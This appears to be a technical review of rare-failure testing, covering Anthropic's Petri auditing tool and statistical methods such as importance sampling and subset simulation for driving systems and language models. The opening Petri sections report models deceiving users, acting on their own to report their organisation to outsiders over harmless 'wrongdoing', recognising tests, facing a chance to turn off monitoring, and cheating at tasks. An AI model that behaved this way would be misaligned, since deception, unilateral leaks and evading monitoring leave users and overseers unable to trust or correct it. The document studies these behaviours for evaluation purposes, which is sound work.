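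The auditor can go back to an earlier point to try several continuations of a promising start, which is also the purpose of repeating seeds in adaptive stress testing. But Petri has no likelihood term, because nobody has a model of how likely each message or file would be in real use. Early auditors often built obviously artificial situations. Some kept pressing a model that had refused, and others gave up after one refusal. In tests of whether a model would report wrongdoing unprompted, the auditor sometimes hinted that it should, so those tests measured whether the model followed instructions. Anthropic reduced these problems by revising the auditor's instructions.

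In October 2025 Anthropic ran 111 instructions on 14 models, with five models taking turns as auditor and judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 performed about equally and were the safest on most dimensions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Kimi K2 deceived users most, although Kimi K2 often failed to use its tools correctly, which makes its results harder to interpret.

The auditors also found models trying to report their organisation to outsiders. Some did so even when the supposed wrongdoing was explicitly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic concludes that the models were partly responding to the scenario's narrative pattern. Few real users would create such a situation, so a sample of ordinary conversations would probably never have revealed this behaviour.

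### Making the audits more realistic

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) adds a classifier that checks what the auditor writes before the model under test sees it, and sends implausible content back for rewriting. The classifier targets avoidable clues that the scenario is a test, such as inconsistent tool results or a user who behaves strangely. Other clues can't be removed without destroying the test. The hospital scenario, for example, needs a way to turn off the monitoring, even if that looks suspicious. Anthropic also added more background to the instructions so that the auditor has less to invent.

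With both changes, the rate at which Claude models said they were being tested fell by a median of 47.3%. The reduction was 37.2% with the classifier alone and 21.7% with the new instructions alone. These figures only cover what the models wrote, and Anthropic has no concrete evidence yet of how the changes affect awareness that the models don't mention.

As the tests became more realistic, the auditors hid the opportunities to misbehave among ordinary material, and some models missed them. Several models therefore took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, which a tester could mistake for better behaviour. A tester should check that the model at least opened the file containing the opportunity before counting the run as a pass.

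Anthropic later released an add-on called Dish, which runs the audits with the model's real system prompt and the software it is deployed with. In a related project on whether models cheat at their tasks, Anthropic gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. A measure of how realistic the audits were rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the models cheated about as often as before. Either the artificial setting had little effect on cheating, or the audits were still too artificial to reveal its effect.

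### The case against proxy scores and failure counts

Li and colleagues argued in July 2025 that many published search results have little statistical meaning. One objection is that a score such as time to collision is only a proxy for danger, and a search that lowers it may never reach the most dangerous scenarios. Foresee's data support this. Naziri and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which encounters would end in failure, using distance, relative speed and time to collision, and at most 41% of the encounters it flagged did.

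They also object to counting failures. DoppelTest, another search tool, produced 52 accidents in 330 scenarios, but only four were distinct. The other 48 repeated them with irrelevant differences. Some accidents also don't reveal a fault in the system under test. A manual analysis of 192 accidents found by the tool AV-Fuzzer showed that other vehicles had caused 151 of them.

Petri's scores have a similar weakness, which Anthropic acknowledges. They depend on how many of the instructions could bring out a given behaviour, and that number is largely arbitrary. Suppose 20 of 181 instructions tempt a model to lie, and the model scores 1 for lying on each of these and 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.11. Adding 20 similar instructions would raise the average to 0.20, although the model hasn't changed.

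Defenders of search can reply that a fault is worth fixing however the tester found it. DoppelTest's four distinct accidents are still worth investigating. Testers use the proxy only to choose which scenarios to run, and the simulator then shows whether a crash happens, so a poor proxy wastes time but doesn't create false crashes. Testers can also group duplicates and remove unavoidable crashes before reporting results. Practitioners seem to agree that search is useful. Song and colleagues consulted practitioners who judged most of the 16 methods for generating critical scenarios to be relevant to their work, though they repeatedly questioned how realistic the scenarios were.

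Counts can also help compare two systems if the search is the same for both. Lee and colleagues looked for cases in which ACAS X failed and TCAS didn't, and then the reverse, in 2,700 encounters each. They found 28 near collisions for ACAS X and 39 for TCAS. But the program kept the ten best sequences from each encounter, so the near collisions are not independent. The ACAS X cases came from 10 encounters and the TCAS cases from 22, a difference that chance would produce about 5% of the time. Separate tests on large sets of encounters are more convincing, and in those ACAS X had 17% to 54% fewer near collisions than TCAS.

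Search works best when similar scenarios have similar results, but Li and colleagues also found that most of the eight open driving systems they tested didn't behave so consistently. Defenders have no good answer to this objection. A car might brake in time for a cut-in at 20 metres and fail at 30 metres because it chose a different manoeuvre, even though testers often assume that a system which passes a hard test will also pass easier versions.

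### When a search finds nothing

A single reproducible failure proves that the system can fail in the simulator, but a search that finds no failures doesn't rule them out. Lee and colleagues' program found no near collision in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters. They couldn't tell whether a near collision was impossible from those starting positions or the program had missed one.

In one test, Foresee missed failures that existed. It tried variants of 25 moments from runs in which Transfuser turned right across traffic, and found no collisions. SelfOracle and random choice also found none. When the researchers replaced Foresee's ranking with a simple list of close encounters, they tried 64 moments and found five collisions.

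How reassuring an empty search is depends on its chance of finding a failure that exists. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that the system has a certain fault, and the search would find it 40% of the time. After an empty search, the chance that the fault exists is

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) = 37.5%.

If the search would find it 95% of the time, the chance falls to about 5%. Testers can estimate this detection rate by planting known faults in the system and measuring the share that the search finds, although planted faults may be easier to find than real ones.

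Formal verification, which checks a mathematical model exhaustively, can prove that a failure is impossible. But the proof covers only the model, and engineers usually have to simplify a large system considerably before they can check it.

A tester who finds nothing should therefore report the version tested, the range of scenarios, the score, the number of runs and the share of planted faults found. For the hospital scenario, the tester might report that two auditors held 500 conversations with the model, which opened the settings file in 430 of them and never turned off the monitoring.

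## Estimating how often a driving system fails

A search can show that a car fails in some cut-ins, but not how often these failures happen on the road. Plain sampling, which draws scenarios from the exposure distribution and counts the failures, takes too many runs when failures are rare. Rare-event methods such as importance sampling need far fewer runs. Their main weakness is that they can give a precise-looking estimate that is far too low.

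### One disturbance and one failure region

Suppose a single number X describes how hard the other car brakes after cutting in, measured in standard deviations from the average. X follows the standard normal distribution (a bell curve), and the system under test crashes whenever X exceeds 4.5. The failure probability p is then 3.4 in a million. In practice, a tester wouldn't know the threshold and would have to run the simulator to find out whether a given X causes a crash.

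In plain sampling, as with road miles, the relative error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of failures observed. If each run fails with probability p, the relative standard error after N runs is about 1/√(Np). Reducing it to 10% (a 95% confidence interval of about ±20%) takes 100/p runs, or 29 million. At ten seconds a run, one computer would take more than nine years.

Importance sampling draws X from a different distribution, here a bell curve of the same width centred at 4.5, so that about half the runs crash. Let f be the density of the exposure distribution and g the density of the sampling distribution. Each crash receives the weight

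w(x) = f(x)/g(x),

and the estimate is the average over all runs, with 0 for every run that doesn't crash. This is correct on average, because drawing from g and multiplying by f/g cancels g:

∫ w(x) g(x) dx = ∫ f(x) dx = p, with both integrals taken over the failure region.

For these two bell curves, the weight is

w(x) = exp(−x²/2) / exp(−(x − 4.5)²/2) = exp(10.125 − 4.5x).

A crash at X = 4.5 counts as 0.00004 of a crash. One at X = 5 counts as only 0.000004, because g increases the frequency of more extreme values by a larger factor.

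*Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) calls the choice of g the key design problem, since it determines the variance. To find the variance here, the tester needs the average squared weight:

∫ f(x)²/g(x) dx from 4.5 upwards = e^20.25 × P(X > 9) ≈ 7.0 × 10⁻¹¹.

The middle step holds because f²/g equals e^20.25 times a bell curve centred at −4.5, and the area under that curve above 4.5 equals the area under a standard bell curve above 9. Subtracting p² leaves a variance of 5.9 × 10⁻¹¹ per run, or 5.1 times p². The relative error after N runs is √(5.1/N), so reaching a 10% error takes about 500 runs instead of 29 million.

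Producing more crashes doesn't necessarily improve the estimate. If the tester centres g at 9, nearly every run crashes, but reducing the error to 10% takes about 10 million runs. This is because most natural crashes happen just above 4.5, and samples from this g almost never fall there.

The ideal distribution g would draw only crashes, in their natural proportions. As O'Kelly and colleagues point out, every weight would then equal p and the estimate would be exact, but a tester would need to know p to build g. Practical methods try to approximate this ideal distribution.

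### The missed-region problem

Suppose the car also crashes when X falls below −4.5, perhaps because it accelerates too hard when the car ahead speeds away. The true failure rate doubles to 6.8 in a million. But a bell curve centred at 4.5 produces a value below −4.5 only about once in 10¹⁹ draws, so after 500 runs the estimate is still about 3.4 in a million, with an error bar of 10%.

The method is still unbiased. A run that landed in the left region would have a weight of more than 10¹³, and over an enormous number of runs such weights would bring the average up to the right value. The error bar is small because the tester calculates it from the actual runs, none of which landed in that region.

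The table compares five sampling distributions when both regions exist:

| Sampling distribution | Runs needed for a true 10% error | Likely result after 500 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 15 million | No crashes |
| Centred at 4.5 | 7 × 10²⁰ | Half the true rate, error bar 10% |
| Half plain, half centred at 4.5 | 15 million | Half the true rate, error bar 15% |
| Centred at 0, but 4.5 times as wide | 2,200 | True rate, error bar 21% |
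| Half centred at 4.5, half at −4.5 | 500 | True rate, error bar 10% |

A tester who knows about both regions can sample both at no extra cost. One who doesn't can look for warning signs:

- **Mix in plain runs.** If half the runs come from the exposure distribution, no weight can exceed 2, so the true error can't be much worse than with plain sampling. But it still takes about 590,000 runs, on average, to hit the left region once.
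- **Check the average weight.** Over all runs, including those without a crash, the weights should average 1. With g centred at 4.5, the average over 500 runs is usually far below 1, even when there is only one region and the estimate is right. With half plain runs it is close to 1, even when the tester has missed the left region.
- **Calculate the effective sample size.** This is the number of equally weighted crashes that would give the same precision, here about 80. It reveals when a few heavy crashes dominate the estimate, but it uses only the crashes already found.
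- **Look at near misses.** About 27 of 10,000 plain runs will have an X beyond 3 in either direction. If the car's safety margin shrinks on both sides, these runs will point to the left region. If the car drives normally all the way down to −4.5, they won't.
- **Start again elsewhere.** A tester can repeat the estimate from several starting points, including failures from an earlier search. This helps if one of them is near the missing region.

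None of these checks can rule out a missed region. Only the plain runs sample all scenarios at their natural frequency, but it takes a very large number of them to put a tight limit on a rare failure rate. By the rule of three, 10,000 plain runs with no crash outside the known region put an upper limit of 3 in 10,000 on the rate of missed failures, which is nearly 90 times the estimated failure rate. Lowering the limit to the estimated rate of 3.4 in a million would take about 880,000 plain runs. A missed region makes the estimate too low, and *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes this kind of error as dangerous and extremely hard to detect.

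### The cross-entropy method

In the example, the tester knew where to centre g. The cross-entropy method finds a suitable place from the runs themselves. It needs a score for how close each run came to a crash, such as the smallest time to collision, and here X itself can serve as the score:

1. Draw 1,000 scenarios from the exposure distribution, run them and rank them by score.
2. Keep the most dangerous tenth. In the example, these are the runs with X above about 1.3.
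3. Weight these runs by f/g, and move the centre of g to their weighted average, about 1.8.
4. Draw 1,000 scenarios from the new g and repeat. The most dangerous tenth now starts at about 3.0, and the centre moves to 3.3. In the third round it would start above 4.5, so the tester uses 4.5 as the cut-off, and the centre moves to 4.7.
5. Draw about 500 fresh scenarios from the final g and calculate the weighted estimate.

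This takes about 3,500 runs. The weights in step 3 pull the centre towards the crashes most common in real traffic rather than the most extreme ones. The name comes from information theory, because each update minimises a measure of the mismatch between g and the ideal distribution.

The method can still miss a region, because a single bell curve of fixed width can't cover both 4.5 and −4.5. If the danger rises equally on both sides, the weighted average stays near 0 and the curve hardly moves. If the danger rises earlier on the right, the curve moves right and the runs no longer reach the left region.

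O'Kelly and colleagues applied the cross-entropy method to driving in 2018. They tested a driving system among five other cars on a simulated 2 km stretch of Californian motorway. About 500 numbers described each scenario, including 404 weights of the neural network that drove the other cars. In scenarios drawn from the learned distribution, the other cars boxed in the tested car, and those behind it drove 20% faster.

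Their figure of "2 to 20 times" is the number of dangerous events per run relative to plain sampling, and it excludes the runs used for learning. For a system that relied mainly on lidar, learning took 100 rounds of 5,000 runs each, and the estimate took another 100,000 runs. The standard error was 8.9 per million for an event with a probability of roughly 1 in 100,000. Plain sampling with all 600,000 runs would have given a standard error of about 4.5 per million. The method did better on a camera-based system, where learning took 20,000 runs and the estimate took 50,000.

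The estimates also tended to be low. The researchers compared the method with plain sampling at four danger thresholds for each system. The method's estimate was lower in seven of the eight comparisons, and in two of them the gap was about 2.5 standard errors. The comparisons overlap, so this could be chance, but the same pattern would appear if the method had missed some regions.

### Subset simulation

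Subset simulation, which comes from structural engineering, splits one tiny probability into several larger ones. The probability of a crash equals the probability of reaching a first level of danger, times the probability of reaching a second level for scenarios already past the first, and so on. A tester can estimate each factor with a modest number of runs:

1. Draw 1,000 scenarios from the exposure distribution, run them and keep the 100 most dangerous. The mildest of these sets the first level.
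2. Make nine new scenarios from each of the 100 through a chain of small random changes. A rule accepts or rejects each change so that the scenarios stay in their natural proportions, a technique called Markov chain Monte Carlo. The tester also rejects any change that takes the scenario back below the level.
3. Combine the 900 new scenarios with the 100 old ones, and keep the 100 most dangerous. These set the next level.
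4. Continue until at least a tenth of the scenarios crash, then multiply the shares together.

For the example with one failure region, the rounds would go roughly like this:

| Round | New runs | Next level of X | Share beyond it | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.28 | 0.1 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 900 | 2.33 | 0.1 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 900 | 3.09 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 900 | 3.72 | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 |
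| 5 | 900 | 4.26 | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 6 | 900 | 4.5 (crash) | 0.34 | 3.4 in a million |

The total is 5,500 runs. Estimating a probability of one in a million takes the same number if the share is 0.1 in every round. If the scenarios in each round were independent, the relative variance would be 0.009 per round, or 0.054 over six rounds, which gives a relative error of 23%. Plain sampling would need about 19 million runs to reach the same error. The real error is larger, because scenarios from the same chain resemble each other.

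Subset simulation doesn't need a formula for g, but it can also miss a region of failures. Suppose the danger rises steadily as X increases, while on the left the car seems perfectly safe until X falls to −4.4. All 100 scenarios kept after the first round are then on the right. Small changes can't move them to the left, because every scenario in between is below the level.

In 2019, Norden and colleagues used a closely related method, adaptive multilevel splitting, to test OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system from Comma AI. The relative variance of the method's estimate grows only with log(1/p), compared with 1/p for plain sampling. They note that the kinds of failure it finds depend on the number of samples and on how well the chains explore the possible scenarios.

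In the test, OpenPilot drove among five other cars in varying weather for up to ten seconds at a time. A run counted as a failure if the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds, so failures included some extreme near misses. About one run in 10,000 failed, which at 20 metres a second is one failure in 1,250 miles. Splitting reduced the variance by up to a factor of ten compared with plain sampling. Training a normalizing flow on the failures and sampling from it as well increased the reduction to about a hundredfold. For events more common than one in 1,000 runs, plain sampling was more efficient than splitting.

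The failures fell into four clusters, which combined sun or rain with low or high relative speeds. In one crash, low sun blinded the camera, and the vision software correctly assigned high uncertainty to the position of the car ahead. The planning software gave this uncertainty too little weight and accelerated into that car. Testing either part separately might have missed the fault.

The rate of one in 1,250 miles applies to the simulated setup rather than to OpenPilot on the road. The simulator had no radar, which most cars with OpenPilot use, and it left out the system that switches OpenPilot off when the driver stops paying attention.

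### Scenarios with many parameters

Real scenarios have many parameters, which makes importance sampling much harder. In the example with two failure regions, the wide bell curve found both in about 2,200 runs. Suppose each scenario also has ten parameters that don't affect whether the car crashes, such as the colours of parked cars, and the tester widens their distributions in the same way. Each extra parameter adds a random factor to the weights and multiplies their average square by 3.2. The number of runs needed rises to about 280 million, compared with 15 million for plain sampling.

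In the May 2026 review by Song and colleagues, staff at a carmaker said they already use techniques like subset simulation and Markov chain Monte Carlo in testing, but called high-dimensional scenario spaces a key limitation of these methods. They said that even simple cases need many parameters and that it is often unclear which ones the published studies include.

Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, reduce the problem by changing very little of the traffic. Most crashes involve only one or two vehicles and a few seconds, so they apply importance sampling only to one nearby car at critical moments. Everything else follows its natural distribution:

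1. At each second, the simulator lists the possible manoeuvres of every nearby car and their natural probabilities.
2. It multiplies each probability by an estimate of how likely the manoeuvre is to cause a crash. This estimate comes from a surrogate, a simple model that stands in for the system under test.
3. It selects the car with the highest total. If every total is zero, nothing changes.
4. With probability ε, the selected car chooses its manoeuvre naturally, and otherwise it chooses in proportion to the products from step 2.
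5. The weight of the whole run is the product, over all adjusted moments, of the natural probability of the chosen manoeuvre divided by the probability the simulator used.

Suppose a car would naturally cut in during a given second with probability 0.001, no other manoeuvre is dangerous and ε is 0.5. The simulator then makes the car cut in about half the time. A cut-in multiplies the run's weight by about 0.002, and any other manoeuvre multiplies it by 2. Ten adjusted moments without a cut-in would give a weight of 1,024, and a single crash in that run could distort the whole estimate. The method avoids this by adjusting only about 1.5 moments per 400-metre test. A language model's output is a similar chain of random choices, and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) shifts those choices by altering the model's parameters.

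Feng and colleagues tested two simple driving models on a simulated motorway. Their method needed 87,400 tests for the first model, about 500 times fewer than the 43.9 million needed by plain simulation. For the second, it needed 23,200 instead of 141 million, about 6,000 times fewer. The two methods agreed on the rates of all five types of crash to within the error the researchers had set. This is strong evidence that the weights were correct and that the method hadn't missed a common type of crash. A tester with a slow, detailed simulator couldn't make the same check, because plain simulation would take too long.

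The gains depend on the surrogate's accuracy. If the surrogate wrongly rates a manoeuvre as harmless, the simulator never makes that manoeuvre more common, and a short test will probably miss the crashes that the manoeuvre causes. The reduction in tests is also uncertain, because each test series ended when its own error bar became small enough. In ten repetitions, the second model needed an average of only 2,270 to 9,400 tests, depending on ε.

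*"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) argues that rarity is a difficulty separate from the number of parameters. A neural network that learns which manoeuvres are dangerous gets almost no useful feedback if nearly all its training runs end safely. Feng and others introduced dense reinforcement learning in 2023 to address this by training only on the critical moments. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) extends the approach and concentrates on the situations where the surrogate and the real system differ most.

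The latest version of this work, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), adds human error to the simulated traffic. Each simulated driver has a small chance of briefly overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare the resulting crashes with real statistics, raise or lower the probability of each kind of error by up to a factor of two, and repeat until the mix of crash types matches. This match doesn't fully validate the traffic, because different sets of errors might produce the same mix among human drivers but different crash rates for an automated car.

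An outsider also couldn't reproduce the weights from the paper, because the formula they depend on doesn't match the text. As printed, the formula for the selected car's behaviour multiplies a probability distribution by 3,000, so the result is no longer a probability distribution. The text instead describes a weighted average like the one from 2021.

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), Liu and colleagues report that the open-source system Autoware.Universe crashed 3.01 times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. *TeraSim* (2025), an earlier evaluation of the same software, reported 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. The later crash rate is about a quarter lower, but its ratio to the human rate is half as large, so the comparison with humans is only approximate. In the earlier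 evaluation, the software received the true positions of surrounding objects, so the rate didn't include crashes caused by faulty detection.

One crash in about 330 miles isn't rare, and plain sampling could estimate this rate to within 10% in about 33,000 simulated miles. At the human rate given in *TeraSim*, 1.86 crashes per million miles, the same precision would take 54 million miles. The Autoware result is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work on a system as safe as a human driver.

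### Deep Importance Sampling and guaranteed upper bounds

Another group of methods tries to find every failure region before estimating the rate. Arief, Cen and colleagues, in *Certifiable Evaluation for Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems using Deep Importance Sampling*, use a neural network to map the regions:

1. Collect a set of scenarios that includes both passes and failures.
2. Train a network to predict which scenarios fail.
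3. Find the most likely scenario in the predicted failure region, exclude everything on the far side of it, and search what remains. Repeat until nothing is left.
4. Build a sampling distribution with a bell curve around each of these scenarios, which the researchers call dominating points.
5. Draw new scenarios from this distribution and run them on the real system.
6. Weight the failures and average.

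In the example, step 3 would find 4.5, exclude everything above it, and then find −4.5. This works only if the network has learned that the left region exists, so the first set of scenarios must contain at least some sign of it. *Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events* (2026) also samples around the most likely failure, using the shape of the failure region near that point. A method that relies on one such point would miss half the failures in the example.

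An earlier version of the method gives an upper bound instead of a direct estimate. It assumes that making a scenario more severe in any respect never turns a failure into a pass. So if the car passes one scenario, it must also pass every scenario that is milder in all respects. The method excludes these milder scenarios and counts all others as possible failures.

Suppose the car passes at X = 4 and the tester has no passes above that. Everything above 4 counts as a possible failure, which gives a bound of about 32 in a million. This bound is safe, but it is more than nine times the true rate if only the right failure region exists. A pass at 4.45 would tighten the bound to 4.3 in a million. But if the left region also exists, the true rate is 6.8 in a million, and the supposedly guaranteed bound is too low. The left region breaks the assumption that lower values of X are milder, since the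 car passes at X = 0 but fails at −4.5.

Real driving systems can also violate the assumption that passing a hard test means passing easier ones, as experiments by Li and colleagues suggested. A tester can look for exceptions but can't confirm that the assumption holds in every scenario.

Arief and colleagues compared the two versions on a classifier that recognises traffic signs. They added random noise to each of the 1,024 pixels of correctly classified images and estimated how often the classifier then made a mistake:

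| Method | Estimated errors per million | Samples for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 2.0 | 18.2 million |
| Deep Importance Sampling | 2.04 | 418,983 |
| Upper bound | 28.8 | 118,370 |

The close match between the first two estimates is partly luck. At 2 errors per million, 18.2 million samples contain only about 36 errors, so the plain estimate is uncertain by about 17%. In an easier test with more noise, the Deep Importance Sampling estimate was 9% too low. Arief and colleagues acknowledge that this method has a much weaker guarantee than the upper bound. They used only the first 100 of a far larger number of dominating points, and finding those 100 took 72 hours.

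The upper bound was 14 times too high in this test. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* explains that the excess grows very quickly with the number of parameters because the first set of scenarios covers too little of the boundary between passes and failures. Collecting new scenarios near the boundary in several batches reduces the excess. A loose bound can still show that a system meets a target, but it is much less useful for choosing between two systems with similar failure rates.

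### When the exposure distribution is wrong

All these estimates depend on f. If the standard deviation of X is 1.1 instead of 1, the probability of exceeding 4.5 rises from 3.4 to about 21 in a million. No sampling method can detect this error, because the simulator uses the same wrong distribution. Norden and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is biased if the traffic model is wrong, though the failures they find can still be useful. The tester can see how much the choice of f matters by recalculating the weights with a different f, without rerunning the simulator.

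*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposes ignoring f and measuring how much of the parameter space is dangerous. This requires no traffic data and gives rare scenarios as much weight as common ones. But a dangerous range from X = 0 to 1.5 would count the same as one from 4.5 to 6, although the car would meet the first in 43% of cut-ins and the second in about 3 in a million.

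## Estimating how often a language model fails

Engineers developed importance sampling and subset simulation for systems whose environments they can describe with numbers, such as how hard another car brakes. A language model responds to text, which has no comparable numerical scale, and a small change in wording can turn a refusal into an answer.

Text also has no obvious exposure distribution. With a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes), there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a model's reliability relative to an "operational profile", which gives the probability of each task in real use. This profile is an exposure distribution, so a tester still has to find a way to obtain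 it.

Most deployed models choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Whether a reply counts as a failure also depends on a grader's judgement, whereas a driving simulator can measure whether two cars touched.

Language models are easier to test than cars in one respect. A model calculates a probability for every possible next token, so a tester who can read these probabilities can work out how likely a particular reply is without waiting for the model to write it.

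### Rare prompts and rare replies

A failure can be rare because few users send the prompt that causes it, or because the model seldom gives a bad reply to a common prompt. Suppose two models each fail once in a million conversations. Model A always fails on one phrasing, which one user in a million uses. Model B has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any prompt.

A tester who draws one reply to each of a million different prompts has a 63% chance of seeing a failure, whichever model is tested. If the tester instead draws 1,000 replies to each of 1,000 prompts, the chance is still 63% for model B but only 0.1% for model A, because the 1,000 prompts probably don't include the phrasing that makes model A fail.

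After release, anyone who learns the phrasing can make model A fail every time, while someone attacking model B would have to send about 700,000 requests for an even chance of causing a failure. But model A's developer has a specific fault to repair.

Real models have both kinds of failure. The methods below mostly deal with one or the other, so their results don't measure the same thing.

### Rare tokens over artificial prompts

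Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied rare prompts in a very simple setting. They had the model always write its most probable token and asked how often a random prompt makes it write one chosen token.

The researchers generated prompts using eight artificial rules. One rule produces "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" and adds random capitals and punctuation. They drew each token independently so that they could calculate the exact probability of any prompt, which importance sampling requires.

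The models were tiny, with one, two or four layers, and the chosen tokens had probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model 65,536 times. To estimate the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 4.3 billion prompts per rule. That many prompts produce a one-in-a-billion token only about four times, so the estimates at the lower end are uncertain by about half.

Two of the methods use importance sampling. The first samples tokens more often if they tend to raise the chosen token's score, and treats each position in the prompt separately. The second changes one token at a time in a Markov chain, so it can also find combinations of tokens that raise the score only when they appear together. The first method did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones, probably because tokens interact more in larger models.

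Wu and Hilton also tried to estimate the probability without finding any prompt that triggers the token, an approach they call activation extrapolation. Their main version works like this:

1. Run the model on ordinary prompts and record its activations just before it chooses a token.
2. Split each set of activations into two parts that are uncorrelated across the prompts.
3. Combine every first part with every second part. From 65,536 runs, this gives 4.3 billion artificial sets of activations.
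4. Calculate the share of these that would produce the chosen token.

Suppose the token appears only when both parts have unusual values, and each part has such a value once in 10,000 runs. In 65,536 runs, each part will have an unusual value six or seven times, but almost certainly never in the same run as the other. Recombining parts from different runs gives an estimate of about one in 100 million. This estimate is right only if the two parts are independent, and parts can be uncorrelated without being independent.

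Importance sampling gave the best estimates, and both approaches beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

which is zero for a perfect estimate. An estimate that is ten times too low scores 6.7 and one that is ten times too high scores 1.4, so the measure is harder on false reassurance. Before scoring, however, they adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true answers for other tokens. A tester of a real model has no true answers to fit, so the raw estimates would probably be worse.

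A follow-up, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), reports that importance sampling often finds no triggering prompt for the rarest tokens and returns an estimate of zero. It also reports that activation extrapolation tends to overestimate rare events. The paper proposes multiplying conditional probabilities over rising score levels, much as subset simulation does.

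Wu and Hilton still think extrapolation is worth pursuing, because some triggers may be impossible to find by search. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that gives a particular hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. They acknowledge that a single bad token would be easy to filter out, and that the failures people worry about involve long replies or actions in the outside world.

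### Maths problems with interchangeable numbers

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses templates to make the prompts more realistic. It varies the names and numbers in nine school maths problems to produce about 100,000 versions of each, and tests three small models on them.

The failures clustered on a few values. In one problem, a juggler has 84 golf balls and 2/7 of them are blue. The open model gpt-oss-20b, set to low reasoning effort, repeatedly answered 12 instead of 24, and 82% of its failures on this template involved the fraction 2/7. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had trouble with 35 × 43, and 81% of its failures on another template involved the number 35.

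This clustering suits the cross-entropy method, which Kim and colleagues ran for ten rounds. They drew 10% to 50% of the final sample from the original distribution.

The best result needed 156 times fewer model runs than plain sampling for the same precision, but the median reduction across the 17 published combinations of model and template was a factor of about 4.6. That median is for the setting with the most votes per question and the smallest share of plain runs.

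Kim and colleagues count a failure only when the majority of several replies is wrong. This voting removes occasional slips and leaves the prompts that the model usually gets wrong. When they raised the number of votes from 4 to 16 for one model and template, the saving rose from a factor of 3.7 to 16.4. They warn that the method may work less well without voting, but most users get a single reply.

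The method can distinguish between models that look equally good on ordinary tests. On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.0254% of problems and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 0.0614%, or 2.4 times as many. But these rates rest on the assumption that every version of the problem is equally common. If users asked about 2/7 half as often, gpt-oss-20b's failure rate on the juggling problem would fall by about 40%.

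### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) take another approach in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They measure how close ordinary test prompts come to causing a failure and extrapolate to the much larger number of prompts after release. Their measure is the elicitation probability p, the share of replies to a prompt that show a given behaviour. A prompt that the model refuses every time in a small test may still have a p of one in a million.

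They then look at how the highest p grows with the number of prompts. Because p can't exceed 1, they first convert it to a score without an upper limit:

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

A higher p always gives a higher ψ. According to extreme value theory, the highest of many independent draws tends under fairly general conditions to follow one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that theirs is the Gumbel family. The chance that a Gumbel variable exceeds x is

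1 − exp(−ε), where ε = exp(−(x − μ)/β),

and μ and β are constants that set its position and spread. For large x, ε is tiny and 1 − exp(−ε) is almost exactly ε. The scores of single prompts have a tail of the same form. The score x that only one prompt in n exceeds therefore satisfies

exp(−(x − μ)/β) = 1/n.

Taking logarithms gives

x = μ + β ln n.

The riskiest prompt's score thus rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. (The equivalent formula in the paper has a sign error.) Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

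For a simplified example, take a test of 1,000 prompts and draw the line through only two points. The tenth-riskiest prompt has p = 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest has p = 10⁻⁴. A straight line in ψ means that every tenfold increase in prompts multiplies −ln p by the same factor, here 4/6:

| One prompt in | Exponent of p | p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | −4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | 0.2% |
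| 100,000 | −1.78 | 1.7% |

If the test had sampled only one reply per prompt, it would almost certainly have found no failures. But the line predicts that the riskiest of 100,000 prompts will produce a failure about once in 60 replies.

The forecast depends heavily on a few prompts. If the riskiest test prompt had p = 10⁻⁴·⁵ instead, the prediction for 100,000 prompts would be 0.3%, almost six times lower. Fitting ten points reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

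### How accurate the extrapolation was

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each of 19 substances. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of them to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the test scores, so its forecasts depended on typical prompts as well as the riskiest ones.

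The extrapolation came within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of forecasts. It was too low in 34% of them, while the baseline was too low in 72%. Underestimates are the more dangerous error, because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

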